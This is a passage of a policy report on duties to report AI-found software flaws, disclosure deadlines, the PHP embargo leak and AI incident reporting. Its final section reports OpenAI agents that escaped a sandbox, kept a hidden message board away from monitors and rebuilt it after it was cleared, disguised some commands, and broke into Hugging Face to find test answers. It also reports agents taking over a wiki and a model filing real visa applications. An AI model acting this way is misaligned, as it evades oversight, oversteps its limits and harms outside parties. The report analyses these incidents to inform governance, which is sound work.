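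The coordinator need not be a government body. On 25 June 2026 about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites, a Linux Foundation project that gives critical open-source software a shared response team and one standard disclosure process. *Policy Pulse* reported that the founders said they started it because AI now finds flaws faster than the existing system can handle them. Akrites could help projects like Larder, if it considers them critical.

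The most contested question about the duty is whether the state should also receive the details. China and the United States have answered it very differently.

### China's compulsory reports

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products took effect on 1 September 2021. Article 7 requires a company that learns of a vulnerability in its own product to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The report must cover the affected versions, the technical characteristics of the flaw and its likely impact. The duty applies whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw, so it is much broader than the one in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Article 9 forbids anyone to give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

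The rules don't formally impose a general duty on finders either. The two-day limit applies to the company that supplies the product, and the rules only encourage others to report. In practice, finders may feel more pressure to report than the rules suggest. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the Log4j flaw, one of the most serious of 2021, to the American foundation that maintains the software. That December, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well.

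### Gold Eagle, the voluntary American clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the US Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with companies that volunteered. Its tasks are to coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm the findings, and help prioritize and distribute patches. The clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, opened in mid-July 2026.

The White House (2026) announced at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities, but gave no figures for how many it had received or helped to fix. The Treasury manages the project, with contributions from CISA and the Defense Department. A senior official told reporters that Gold Eagle would also look for flaws itself using frontier models, including Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026).

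Since then, most of the visible activity has concerned how reports are received. CISA published a fact sheet on 14 August that describes Gold Eagle as software for receiving and confirming reports of AI-found flaws and removing duplicates. Reports arrive through VINCE, the platform of the coordinator CERT/CC. CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* announced that a replacement would launch on 17 September and said that all reports to CISA must go through it after 17 November. Reporting to CISA is voluntary, so this requirement applies only to people who choose to do it.

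Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse which checks findings, removes duplicates and routes fixes to everyone affected would have "real value" if the government ran it well. She doubted that CERT/CC had enough analysts, and reports could wait weeks or months without more money. Lorenc expected most people to keep reporting flaws to maintainers first, and to use Gold Eagle for those that need national coordination. He thought the government would be more useful telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. Infrastructure operators in particular often don't know how a flaw affects them.

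Others doubt that Gold Eagle should exist. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the coding security firm Corridor, said the private sector was already doing the job well and that the government should restaff CISA instead of building something new. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues that Gold Eagle serves to expand state control over AI. It also argues that government clearinghouses fail to deliver timely information, citing the poor record of an existing federal scheme for sharing threat data.

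### Could a state keep the flaws, or lose them?

A government that learns of an unfixed flaw can warn the maintainer, or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on people. This worry applies to the United States as well as China. The United States has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. The executive order requires the Treasury to consult the director of the National Security Agency about the clearinghouse, and that agency both defends American systems and breaks into foreign ones.

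Microsoft's 2022 *Digital Defense Report* linked a rise in the use of zero-days by Chinese state hackers to the first full year of the 2021 rules. The timing is circumstantial evidence, since hackers may have found more flaws for other reasons.

Even an honest government could lose control of the vulnerability reports it collects. Moussouris called a central store of unpatched vulnerabilities "a juicy target" because attackers could get everything from one database instead of breaking into a thousand companies. The two dangers combined in the WannaCry attack, which by most accounts spread using an exploit that the NSA had built for a Windows flaw, kept secret and then lost control of.

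Defenders of central reporting have some decent replies. Governments can now use AI to find flaws themselves, so withholding reports won't stop them from building a stockpile. Officials also know which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so they can help maintainers decide what to fix first. And large private stores already exist, such as Anthropic's database of thousands of unfixed flaws, which is a target whether or not Gold Eagle has a copy.

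These replies support telling the government about some flaws, such as those that attackers are exploiting or that threaten a power grid, but not about every flaw. If the maintainer always learns of a flaw at least as early as the state does, the state has less time to use it before a patch appears. A company can also prove to the state that it is reporting the flaws it finds, without handing over their details.

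### Anthropic's ledger of hashes

A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, but changing one letter gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the document. A company can therefore publish the string today and the document months later, and anyone can check that the company hasn't altered the document in between.

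Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how the company does this with the flaws its models find. If Halden copied the system for Larder, it would work as follows:

1. Halden writes a file in a fixed format with the project's name, the location of the flaw, its severity, a description and the steps to reproduce it. The file also contains a hash of the sample photograph.
2. Halden computes the file's hash and publishes only that string and a date. An attacker who reads the ledger can't tell that it concerns Larder.
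3. After Halden has told the volunteers, the ledger also shows that the report has gone out, the severity and the date of discovery.
4. When the disclosure period ends, Halden publishes the file. Ana downloads it, computes the hash herself and compares it with the old string. If Halden had quietly changed "high" to "low" in the meantime, the two would not match.

The file needs plenty of detail for this to be safe. If it contained only "Larder, photograph size", an attacker could hash a long list of likely phrases and look for a match.

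Anthropic's ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. Outsiders have already used it to hold the company to its commitments. In June, the security company VulnCheck counted 168 findings that would reach Anthropic's 90-day deadline within a month, and called that month "the real test" of whether Anthropic would follow its policy.

The ledger is stronger evidence of what Anthropic found than of when it found it. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or first listed it. An outsider can be sure only that an entry existed by the time somebody saved a copy of the page. Outsiders also can't use the ledger to discover a flaw that the company never entered. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, the public sees the hash and the date but never learns what the flaw was. Some withdrawals are innocent, such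 as the removal of duplicates, but outsiders have to take the company's word for that.

A law could easily fix the problem with dates by requiring developers to file each hash with the regulator on the day they confirm the flaw. The regulator would get a reliable timestamp, and anyone who broke into its database would find only hashes, which don't reveal the flaws. Missing entries are harder to deal with, because finding them would take an auditor or a whistleblower.

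### Exemptions

The duty to report should have some clear exemptions. A company should fix flaws it finds in its own products but should not have to report them. The duty should also exempt flaws that are already public, flaws put deliberately into programs for practicing hacking, and flaws in malware, because reporting those would help the criminals who use it. Flaws in AI models themselves need a separate rule.

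A duty to report is harder to apply to closed-source software. Anthropic's policy covers such software only where the company has permission to do security research. If Halden's model examined a program in breach of the program's licence, reporting the flaw would mean admitting the breach. Exempting Halden from the duty would leave the flaw unreported, so it would be better to bar the program's maker from using the report as evidence against the sender. The maker could still sue if it learned of the breach some other way.

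Governments will want a national security exemption. If it's broad, a developer with a defence contract could claim it for its whole security team. A tolerable version would require a named official to give written approval for each flaw withheld, and would expire after a fixed period.

Put together, the draft might read like this:

1. An organisation that uses a covered model and confirms a vulnerability in software it does not maintain must report it privately to the maintainer.
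2. A vulnerability is confirmed when a person or an automated test has reproduced it. The organisation must check any finding that the model rates high or critical within a fixed time.
3. If the maintainer does not respond, or the flaw affects several maintainers, the report goes to a recognised coordinator.
4. Developers and evaluators must lodge a hash of each confirmed finding with the regulator on the same day. The regulator gets the details only if there is evidence of an attack or a serious threat to critical infrastructure.
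5. No contract may prevent a report under this rule, and nobody may use a report made in good faith as evidence against the person or organisation that sent it.
6. The exemptions are those above, and the one for national security expires.

### Three test cases

Suppose first that Halden's own security team runs the model over 200 popular open-source projects and confirms the Larder flaw on 5 October. The draft handles this well. Halden lodges the hash that day and writes to the volunteers, and if they don't answer, it contacts a coordinator. Careful developers already do most of this, but the draft would also bar less careful ones from keeping the flaw for a product demonstration.

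In the second case, a bank uses Halden's model under a contract that stops Halden from seeing its sessions. While checking its own phone app, the bank confirms the flaw in Larder. Halden has no duty to report the flaw because it doesn't know about it, so the bank must write to the volunteers.

The bank's lawyers may hesitate to let it report a flaw. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) quotes a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that feeding vulnerabilities into Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. Under the draft, the bank tells two volunteers and not its regulator, and the fifth clause limits how anyone can use the report. American companies have otherwise relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for protection when they share threat information, and an official quoted by The Record named it as the law that makes Gold Eagle possible.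 *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (Wiley, 2026), published by a law firm, notes that the act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. The duty to report would be permanent, so it shouldn't depend on a protection that can lapse.

The duty to report is hard to enforce. If a bank finds a flaw and says nothing, probably nobody will ever know, and the duty is useless if the customer is a criminal. Restricting access to the model helps a little, because a developer that vets its customers can require them to report flaws before letting them in. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control over the people who download it.

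The third case exposes the most problems. Halden hires an outside evaluator to test whether the model can break into a photo app on an isolated computer. The evaluator has planted a known flaw for the model to find. On attempt 312, the model instead gets in through the unknown flaw in Larder. The automated scoring system records a success, and nobody reads the log for three weeks.

It isn't clear that anyone has confirmed a vulnerability here, because the scoring system recorded that the attack worked but not how. The draft needs another sentence requiring evaluators to check successful attacks for flaws they didn't plant. Once the evaluator identifies the Larder flaw, it must report it, even if its contract with Halden promises secrecy. The evaluator may be tempted to keep the flaw secret, since a flaw that no model has seen in its training data makes an excellent test question, but the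 draft rightly has no exemption for that.

Now suppose the evaluator is the National Security Agency, which decides whether models qualify for the voluntary federal review. The order directs officials to measure how well a model can hack but, as *Policy Pulse* complained in June, sets no procedure for getting the flaws the model finds to defenders. The agency would have an obvious use for the Larder flaw and could invoke the national security exemption. If it did, the volunteers would learn of the flaw only when the exemption expired.

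## Setting disclosure deadlines that maintainers can meet

The draft duty makes Halden tell Larder's two volunteers about the flaw, but it doesn't specify how long Halden must keep the flaw secret afterward. Security researchers have often given maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and many maintainers already take longer than that. In November 2026, Anthropic and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, announced three days apart that they would shorten this period, eventually to 30 days for serious flaws.

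### When a shorter deadline is safer

A deadline puts pressure on maintainers who might otherwise leave a flaw unfixed for years. It also limits the time attackers have to find the same flaw before a patch comes out. But if the deadline passes without a patch, publication reveals the flaw to attackers before users can fix it.

The right length depends on how soon attackers would find the flaw anyway, and on how much faster maintainers work under pressure. Suppose attackers have a 20% chance each month of finding the Larder flaw by themselves (an invented figure), and the volunteers always finish on the last day allowed. The chance that attackers find it before the patch is then:

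- with a 90-day deadline, 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%;
- with a 30-day deadline, 1 − 0.8, or 20%.

The short deadline is better here. But suppose the volunteers need 60 days whatever the deadline. With a 90-day deadline, attackers have a 36% chance of finding the flaw before the patch. With a 30-day deadline, attackers are certain to know about the flaw, because Halden publishes it on day 30, and they have another 30 days to use it before the patch.

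If the chance of someone else finding the same flaw were only 1% a month, a 90-day wait would carry a risk of about 3%, and there would be little reason to hurry anyone. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that 90 days made sense when a flaw was likely to stay private for months. The company now sees different finders discovering the same flaws more often, though it gives no rate. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* describes a case involving OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, where another security company had supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the flaw. That case involved two defenders, but the most important number is how often attackers find the same flaws, which nobody can easily observe.

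### The new deadlines

Anthropic's new periods apply to reports it sends from 1 January 2027. Project Zero is shortening its deadline in steps.

| | Anthropic, reports before 2027 | Anthropic, reports from 2027 | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 90 days | 30 days | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 |
| Other flaws | 90 days | 45 days | The same as for serious flaws |
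| Flaws that attackers are already exploiting | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Extension if a fix is close | 14 days | 14 days | None |
| Wait between the patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days | None |

In Ana's case, the volunteers released their patch on day 40. Under Anthropic's new policy, they would miss the 30-day deadline, but the extension would cover them, and the full details would follow on day 70. Under Project Zero's rules, the details would come out on day 90 now and on day 60 from February 2027. From January 2028, they would come out on day 30, ten days before the patch.

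Anthropic's deadlines are flexible. It generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating, so rating a flaw "medium" instead of "high" gives the maintainer 15 more days. It can also grant another seven days for an exploited flaw if the maintainer is working on a fix. For flaws in critical infrastructure, or ones that require a change to an internet standard, it will agree on a timetable with the vendor.

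Anthropic's new disclosure deadlines don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that Anthropic did not say which deadline those findings follow.

Anthropic has also been slow to enforce its own deadlines. In June, Garrity found ten flaws that had passed the 90-day limit and were still unpublished. In November, Anthropic acknowledged it was still holding overdue reports of high- and critical-severity flaws, and gave their maintainers 30 more days. The delay may have been kind to the maintainers, but users of the software had no warning in the meantime.

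Project Zero, by contrast, has removed nearly all discretion. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it publishes on the set day whether or not a patch exists. The team can still make exceptions to prevent very widespread harm, but it has made only five in 12 years. Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) explains that the team can no longer negotiate over each flaw because it now finds several a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

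Project Zero used to wait up to 30 days after a patch before publishing details, to give people time to install it. Silvanovich argues that this wait now gives a false sense of secrecy, because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. Anthropic has kept a wait of the same length. The argument is convincing when attackers are skilled and have good models, and publishing the details also helps defenders recognise an attack. But less capable attackers may still need those details, which is a reason to keep a short wait for software that people update slowly.

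The two organisations also disagree about whether severity should affect deadlines. Anthropic gives maintainers less time to fix more severe flaws. Silvanovich rejects this because severity affects how much harm a flaw can do, not how likely attackers are to find it. That seems right, but a maintainer with 20 reports and time for five needs some way to choose which to fix first. Project Zero reports only serious flaws, so it can avoid this problem more easily than Anthropic can.

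Before changing its policy, Project Zero consulted the companies to which it reports the most flaws. They warned that a sudden cut in the deadline would give attackers details of unfixed flaws while companies were still improving their processes. They also expected staff to fix flaws with a deadline before worse flaws without one, and some companies to stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. These objections explain the gradual schedule, and they apply even more strongly to volunteers, who can't hire anyone to prepare for 2028.

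### How the PHP secret got out

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. In October 2026, its maintainers had to release emergency patches for two critical flaws. At least one let an attacker run commands on a website's server without a password.

PHP's maintainers had known about that flaw since a security audit in 2024, but the fix stalled and restarted for months. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) quotes the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, on the reasons. Every possible fix had drawbacks, such as breaking older programs, and the security team, which worked by consensus, couldn't agree. Nobody knew of a way to use the flaw to take over a server, and the few engineers with the right knowledge were busy with other work.

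In August 2026 the security firm Calif found the flaw again using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. Another firm, Wiz, found both flaws independently. OpenAI, the maintainers and several security companies then spent about two months preparing patches in secret. Krazit (2026) writes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that they "almost pulled it off".

The group planned to publish on Thursday 22 October, but the news leaked that Tuesday. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, traces the leak to an anonymous forum post, a screenshot of an exploit tool, and a security company's public confirmation that the flaws were real. A forum user later admitted posting the news without knowing about any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. PHP brought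 its release forward by a day, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution.

One company, Chainguard, had also shipped the fixes early. Gooding (2026) reported the PHP Foundation's complaint in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of attacks justified protecting customers immediately. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, disputes those reports and calls the decision wrong. Most disclosure policies shorten the wait when attacks begin. Lorenc's reason would be a good one if the evidence were solid, but nobody had agreed in advance who would judge the evidence.

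Daubois adds that the leaked accounts were right about how serious the flaw was but wrong about most of the details people needed in order to act. People repeating the rumours kept recommending one setting as the fix and left out the workaround that was useful. A group that keeps a flaw secret should therefore have a short, accurate warning ready to publish at any moment.

The case supports having a deadline, since without one the flaw went unfixed for two years, but it gives less support to a 30-day deadline. Even if the finders had reported the flaw on the last day of August, a 30-day period would have ended on 30 September and a 14-day extension on 14 October, a week before the patch. The patch took this long even though the project was famous and OpenAI's engineers were helping.

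### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI based a general plan for critical flaws in widely used software on this experience. The plan, as described by Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, has five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use frontier models to look for ways around the patch.
2. Some affected organisations get a head start. A hosting company, for example, might test a workaround.
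3. The group brings in governments. For PHP, these included the White House and CISA.
4. Once the plans are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the release, the group publishes guidance and helps people to install the patch.

The maintainers make the final decision on who is told about a flaw early. They consider what an organisation does to protect others, how long it needs, and whether it can keep the flaw secret. They review the timetable if the flaw leaks, if attackers start using it, or if slow progress on the fix puts users at greater risk.

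The plan does not specify how many days each period should last. OpenAI has asked maintainers and researchers how long the periods should be, and how to weigh early warnings against the risk of leaks, which grows with each stage. The plan also takes a lot of work. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how a coalition of maintainers, researchers and security providers worked for two months on two PHP flaws. Nobody could do that for the thousands of flaws that Anthropic has reported, so most of them need a simpler routine.

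### Are maintainers keeping up?

Anthropic's figures for open-source software on 2 November 2026 show how many flaws reach each step:

| Step | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Judged to be real | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after outside review, 3,225 without it |
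| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71% of those reported |
| Patched | 629 | 12% of those reported |

The outside firms confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had sent only 1,862 reports by that route. Some of the others were probably duplicates, though many have yet to be reported. No deadline applies to those yet, because the disclosure period starts only when the maintainer gets a report.

The 12% figure is lower because many of the reports are recent. Suppose a project receives 100 reports in January, patches them all by April, and receives 700 more on 31 October. Its patched share falls from 100% to 12.5% that day, although nobody has slowed down. Some of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger date from 31 October, two days before the count.

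One rough correction is to count only the 1,596 reports that Anthropic had sent when Garrity examined the ledger in June, all of which were at least four months old by November. Even if all 629 patches were for reports in that group, only 39% of the group would have had a known patch. The true share must be lower, since some of the patches surely fixed flaws reported later. Most of the early reports went out without outside checks, some flaws may not be worth fixing, and Anthropic may not know about every patch. Still, most of these reports seem to have passed 90 days without a fix, and the new limit for serious flaws is 30 days.

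Mosk's study of Project Glasswing looks more encouraging. It compares 13 large firms with access (the twelve launch partners and IBM) with 267 excluded Chinese firms. It subtracts the change in disclosures at the Chinese firms from the change at the Glasswing firms, so anything that affected both groups equally cancels out. By this measure, access raised disclosures by about 120%, or about 36 flaws a month on top of the 29 that the average Glasswing firm had been disclosing.

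The firms did not become slower at fixing flaws. Mosk tested this with flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which records when it tells the vendor about a flaw and publishes once the vendor has shipped a fix. The results rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But before they had the model, the firms fixed only 28% of such flaws within 90 days, so a 30-day deadline would be hard even for some of the richest companies in the world.

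The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure also fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. But the number of exploited flaws did not change when Mosk compared the firms with large firms outside China, although the counts are too imprecise to rule out a moderate change in either direction. The lower share therefore doesn't mean attacks became rarer. If attackers exploit 7 of 400 flaws in one month and 7 of 800 in another, the share halves but the number of exploited flaws stays the same.

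The estimate also depends on the comparison group. Disclosures rose by only about 40% relative to 26 large firms outside China, in data that end in May, and that estimate is less certain. Anthropic also chose which firms got access, and Chinese firms disclose under different rules. The study doesn't show whether users installed the patches.

Mosk's results and Anthropic's dashboard don't really conflict. They probably differ partly because large vendors pay security teams while many open-source projects depend on volunteers. They also count different things. Anthropic counts a flaw from the day it sends the report. Mosk's measures of speed cover only flaws that vendors have fixed and disclosed, so a vendor with ten quick fixes and 1,000 unfixed flaws would look fast.

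Large vendors may well have a backlog too. Mosk notes that Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month, most of them undisclosed, while the group's disclosures rose by only about 470 a month. A regulator could find out by requiring developers to publish the share of their reports that maintainers patch within 30, 60 and 90 days, with separate figures for companies and volunteer projects.

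### What the law should settle

A legal deadline should bind the finder. A law that ordered Larder's volunteers to produce a patch in 30 days would probably make them abandon the project, leaving nobody to fix it. But the law can reasonably require companies that sell software to fix their products.

The statute shouldn't fix the number of days for ordinary flaws, because Anthropic and Project Zero have just shown how quickly such numbers go out of date. A regulator should set the deadlines and give notice before shortening them. Project Zero's schedule is a sensible model for companies that sell software, but unpaid maintainers should keep 90 days for now. Silvanovich's objection to severity tiers applies here too, since attackers don't care whether a maintainer is paid. But a shorter deadline only helps if it leads to a faster patch, and it can't do that when maintainers don't have time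 to write one.

These clauses could follow the draft reporting duty:

1. The disclosure period starts when the maintainer receives a report with steps to reproduce the flaw. If the maintainer doesn't respond, it starts when a coordinator receives the report.
2. The regulator sets the periods and reviews them every year. If there is reliable evidence of attacks, the period is seven days.
3. When the period ends, the finder must publish a warning that tells users how to protect themselves, unless a coordinator has approved a delay in writing.
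4. A finder may hold back confirmed flaws to keep to a pace that it has agreed with the maintainer, but only for a fixed time. After that, it must pass them to a coordinator.

Under the third clause, Anthropic would have needed approval from someone outside the company to leave its overdue reports unpublished. The clause also separates the warning from the technical details, which Anthropic's policy does not clearly do. Garrity complained that Anthropic promised in one sentence of the policy to release details as soon as a patch came out, and in another to wait after the patch. Both sentences are still there, with shorter periods. Even a warning without details carries some risk, because an attacker who learns which part of a program is faulty can use a model to search that part for the flaw.

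The fourth clause corrects a problem in the reporting duty. If Halden confirmed 300 flaws in Larder, the duty as drafted would make it send two people 300 reports at once. But an unlimited right to hold reports back would let Halden postpone the deadline indefinitely.

The statute should leave other decisions to coordinators and maintainers, including who gets an early warning, whether a difficult fix deserves more time, and what to do after a leak. PHP's maintainers moved their release within about a day, and no legislator could have specified in advance when that would be right. For these decisions, the law should only require the coordinator to keep a record and publish the number and length of the delays it approves.

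### Who pays for the fixes

Help for maintainers has so far been voluntary. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme, started in June, in which security engineers help with patches and review findings before maintainers see them. Anthropic scans critical open-source projects for free and offers eligible maintainers six months of its Claude Ultra subscription. At the launch of Glasswing, it also promised $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Divided among the 5,087 reports, that money would come to less than $800 each.

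In *A structural failure*, Constantin (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation wants the companies that run on PHP to pay for the language's security. This is fair because they benefit most from the fixes, but each company can wait for the others to contribute. A compulsory levy would solve that problem. New York already makes large AI developers pay towards the cost of the office that oversees them, and a similar charge could fund the fixes.

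The levy should depend on a developer's revenue, not on how many flaws it reports, because a charge per report would reward developers for finding fewer flaws. Large companies that build products on open-source code could also contribute. A coordinator could spend the money on the projects with the most serious unfixed flaws.

Money will not make every fix quick. PHP's engineers disagreed about which fix was safe, and few people knew the code well enough to decide. Most of Larder's needs are simpler. The levy could pay for an engineer to test the six-line patch that Halden's model wrote, so the volunteers would only have to approve it.

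## Writing a duty to report incidents and dangerous capabilities

A patch for Larder would protect phone owners, but it wouldn't tell anyone why Halden's model had used the flaw to leave its test. That takes a second kind of reporting duty, about what models do and what they can do. A drafter has three possible triggers to keep apart:

- **Harm that has occurred**, such as a break-in, a death or a power cut.
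- **A near miss**, such as a model that gets out of its test environment but reaches nothing that matters.
- **A dangerous capability**, which the developer discovers before anything has gone wrong.

Existing law mostly applies only after harm has occurred. In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since adopted a requirement, which was in force when the best-known incident so far took place.

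### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased research model, could exploit software flaws. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. Apparently without being told to, the models escaped the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

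*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reports that some 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on their own) had been coordinating through a message board inside OpenAI, and that about 700 joined the attack. Most of the test tasks they discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. Only after that did OpenAI recognise the intruders as its own, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

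Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, which draws on a talk OpenAI staff gave in August, describes a warning that came before the break-in. OpenAI's monitoring had missed the message board, which came to light after roughly two months because of an unrelated outage. OpenAI cleared the board and closed the flaws that had made it possible, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days, and the break-in followed. OpenAI therefore had a serious near miss before its models harmed anyone outside the company, and no law clearly required it to report it.

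### Did EU law require a report?

OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Sources disagree on whether OpenAI had to report it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Küsters thinks the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules.

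Part of the trouble is that the Act defines a serious incident as an event in which an "AI system" causes one of four kinds of harm, even indirectly, while Article 55 puts the reporting duty on companies that provide models. Under the Act, a model is a component that becomes a system once somebody adds things like an interface. The mismatch matters little for OpenAI's agents, which probably count as systems, because OpenAI made both the models and the agents. It matters more if a thief copies the weights of Halden's model. No AI system has malfunctioned in that case, so the theft may not be a serious incident under the Act, although the Code of Practice treats serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable.

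The definition also requires harm to have happened. Nobody died in the Hugging Face incident and no critical infrastructure failed. A lawyer could call a compromised server "serious harm to property", but the known damage was limited. Fischer and Presta note that non-binding Commission guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which concerns the parallel duty for high-risk systems, lists early warning as the first aim of incident reporting, but a definition that requires harm provides little early warning.

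Küsters objects that Article 55's reporting duty covers only models already on the market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point. The exemption doesn't extend to real-world testing, but MLex (2026) reported that it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes a contained test and affects real systems. One could argue that the test became a real-world test when the models reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that "real-world testing" means a planned trial, not an accident.

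Bastians and Herbosch are probably right about this incident, but largely because of two facts particular to OpenAI. It had signed the Code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so if OpenAI recognised its models on 16 July, a first report was due by 21 July. It had also publicly released one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, a week before Hugging Face's announcement, so Küsters's description of an unreleased model fits only part of the event, though by OpenAI's account the larger part. A company that never signed the Code and had the same accident with an unreleased model could plausibly argue that it had no obligation to the AI Office.

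It is less clear that OpenAI had a duty to report another incident. In the spring of 2026, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, writing roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI filed an EU report on this too. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds that the incident doesn't obviously fit any of the four harms. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the Code sets no obvious reporting deadline for a model that behaves in ways nobody intended, with no concrete consequence.

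### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Arnold and Llerena run the Hugging Face incident through the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of its four categories require actual harm, at a minimum bodily injury, so they don't apply. That leaves deception by the model, which has three conditions:

1. **The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** In July the public couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything. Hochberg cites an outside investigation, which METR and Redwood Research published in late August, for the finding that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts examined. OpenAI replied that no attempt it saw had affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. It is unclear whether failed deception counts.
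2. **It happened outside a test designed to provoke it.** This is probably met. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside a closed environment, and an attack on a real company was no part of the plan.
3. **It demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest to meet, because breaking into a website to cheat on a test is a long way from the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage that the laws call catastrophic.

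Californian officials said the incident did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

Under this kind of trigger, a company would have to finish investigating before it could know whether it had to file the report that starts an investigation. For the first condition, the best evidence of deception came out about six weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, while California's reporting deadline is 15 days. Arnold and Llerena would keep deception and loss of control as sufficient grounds for a report but no longer require either.

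New York's RAISE Act would probably not have required a report either, had it been in force, because it uses the same definition. If a regulator had found all three conditions met, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report. That deadline would have fallen on about 19 July if OpenAI recognised its models on the 16th. The report could still have lacked detail. Arnold and Llerena describe the existing laws as requiring little more than the date and a brief summary.

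More general laws fill few of these gaps. Merken and Scarcella explain that listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if they determine it is material to investors, and that all 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. Neither rule applies if a model breaks into a server but exposes no such data and the incident is not material to investors.

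### Control incidents and near misses

Three US agencies published voluntary guidance in October 2026 that contains a much better trigger. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) sets out the guidance's two main terms. A **control incident** occurs when an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A **control near miss** falls short of that but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

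The Hugging Face break-in fits the first term without any argument about property or intentions, and the German wiki very probably does too. A case that Anthropic disclosed in October also fits. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. This case would be hard to fit under the EU's or California's definition, but a regulator would surely want to know about it.

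The guidance excludes events that an attacker directs, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. This exclusion makes sense for studying how agents evade their controls, but a statute can't adopt it in full. If a criminal gets Halden's model to attack a hospital, Halden should have to report the attack under the harm trigger.

Thallam and Küsters disagree about what these incidents have in common. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames faulty test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic rather than models outsmarting anyone, and thinks years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented the failures. He suggests that Congress could plausibly set up a federal incident-reporting regime. Küsters puts more weight on the model that rebuilt its message board two days after OpenAI had cleared it, and concludes that fixing individual flaws is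 no longer enough.

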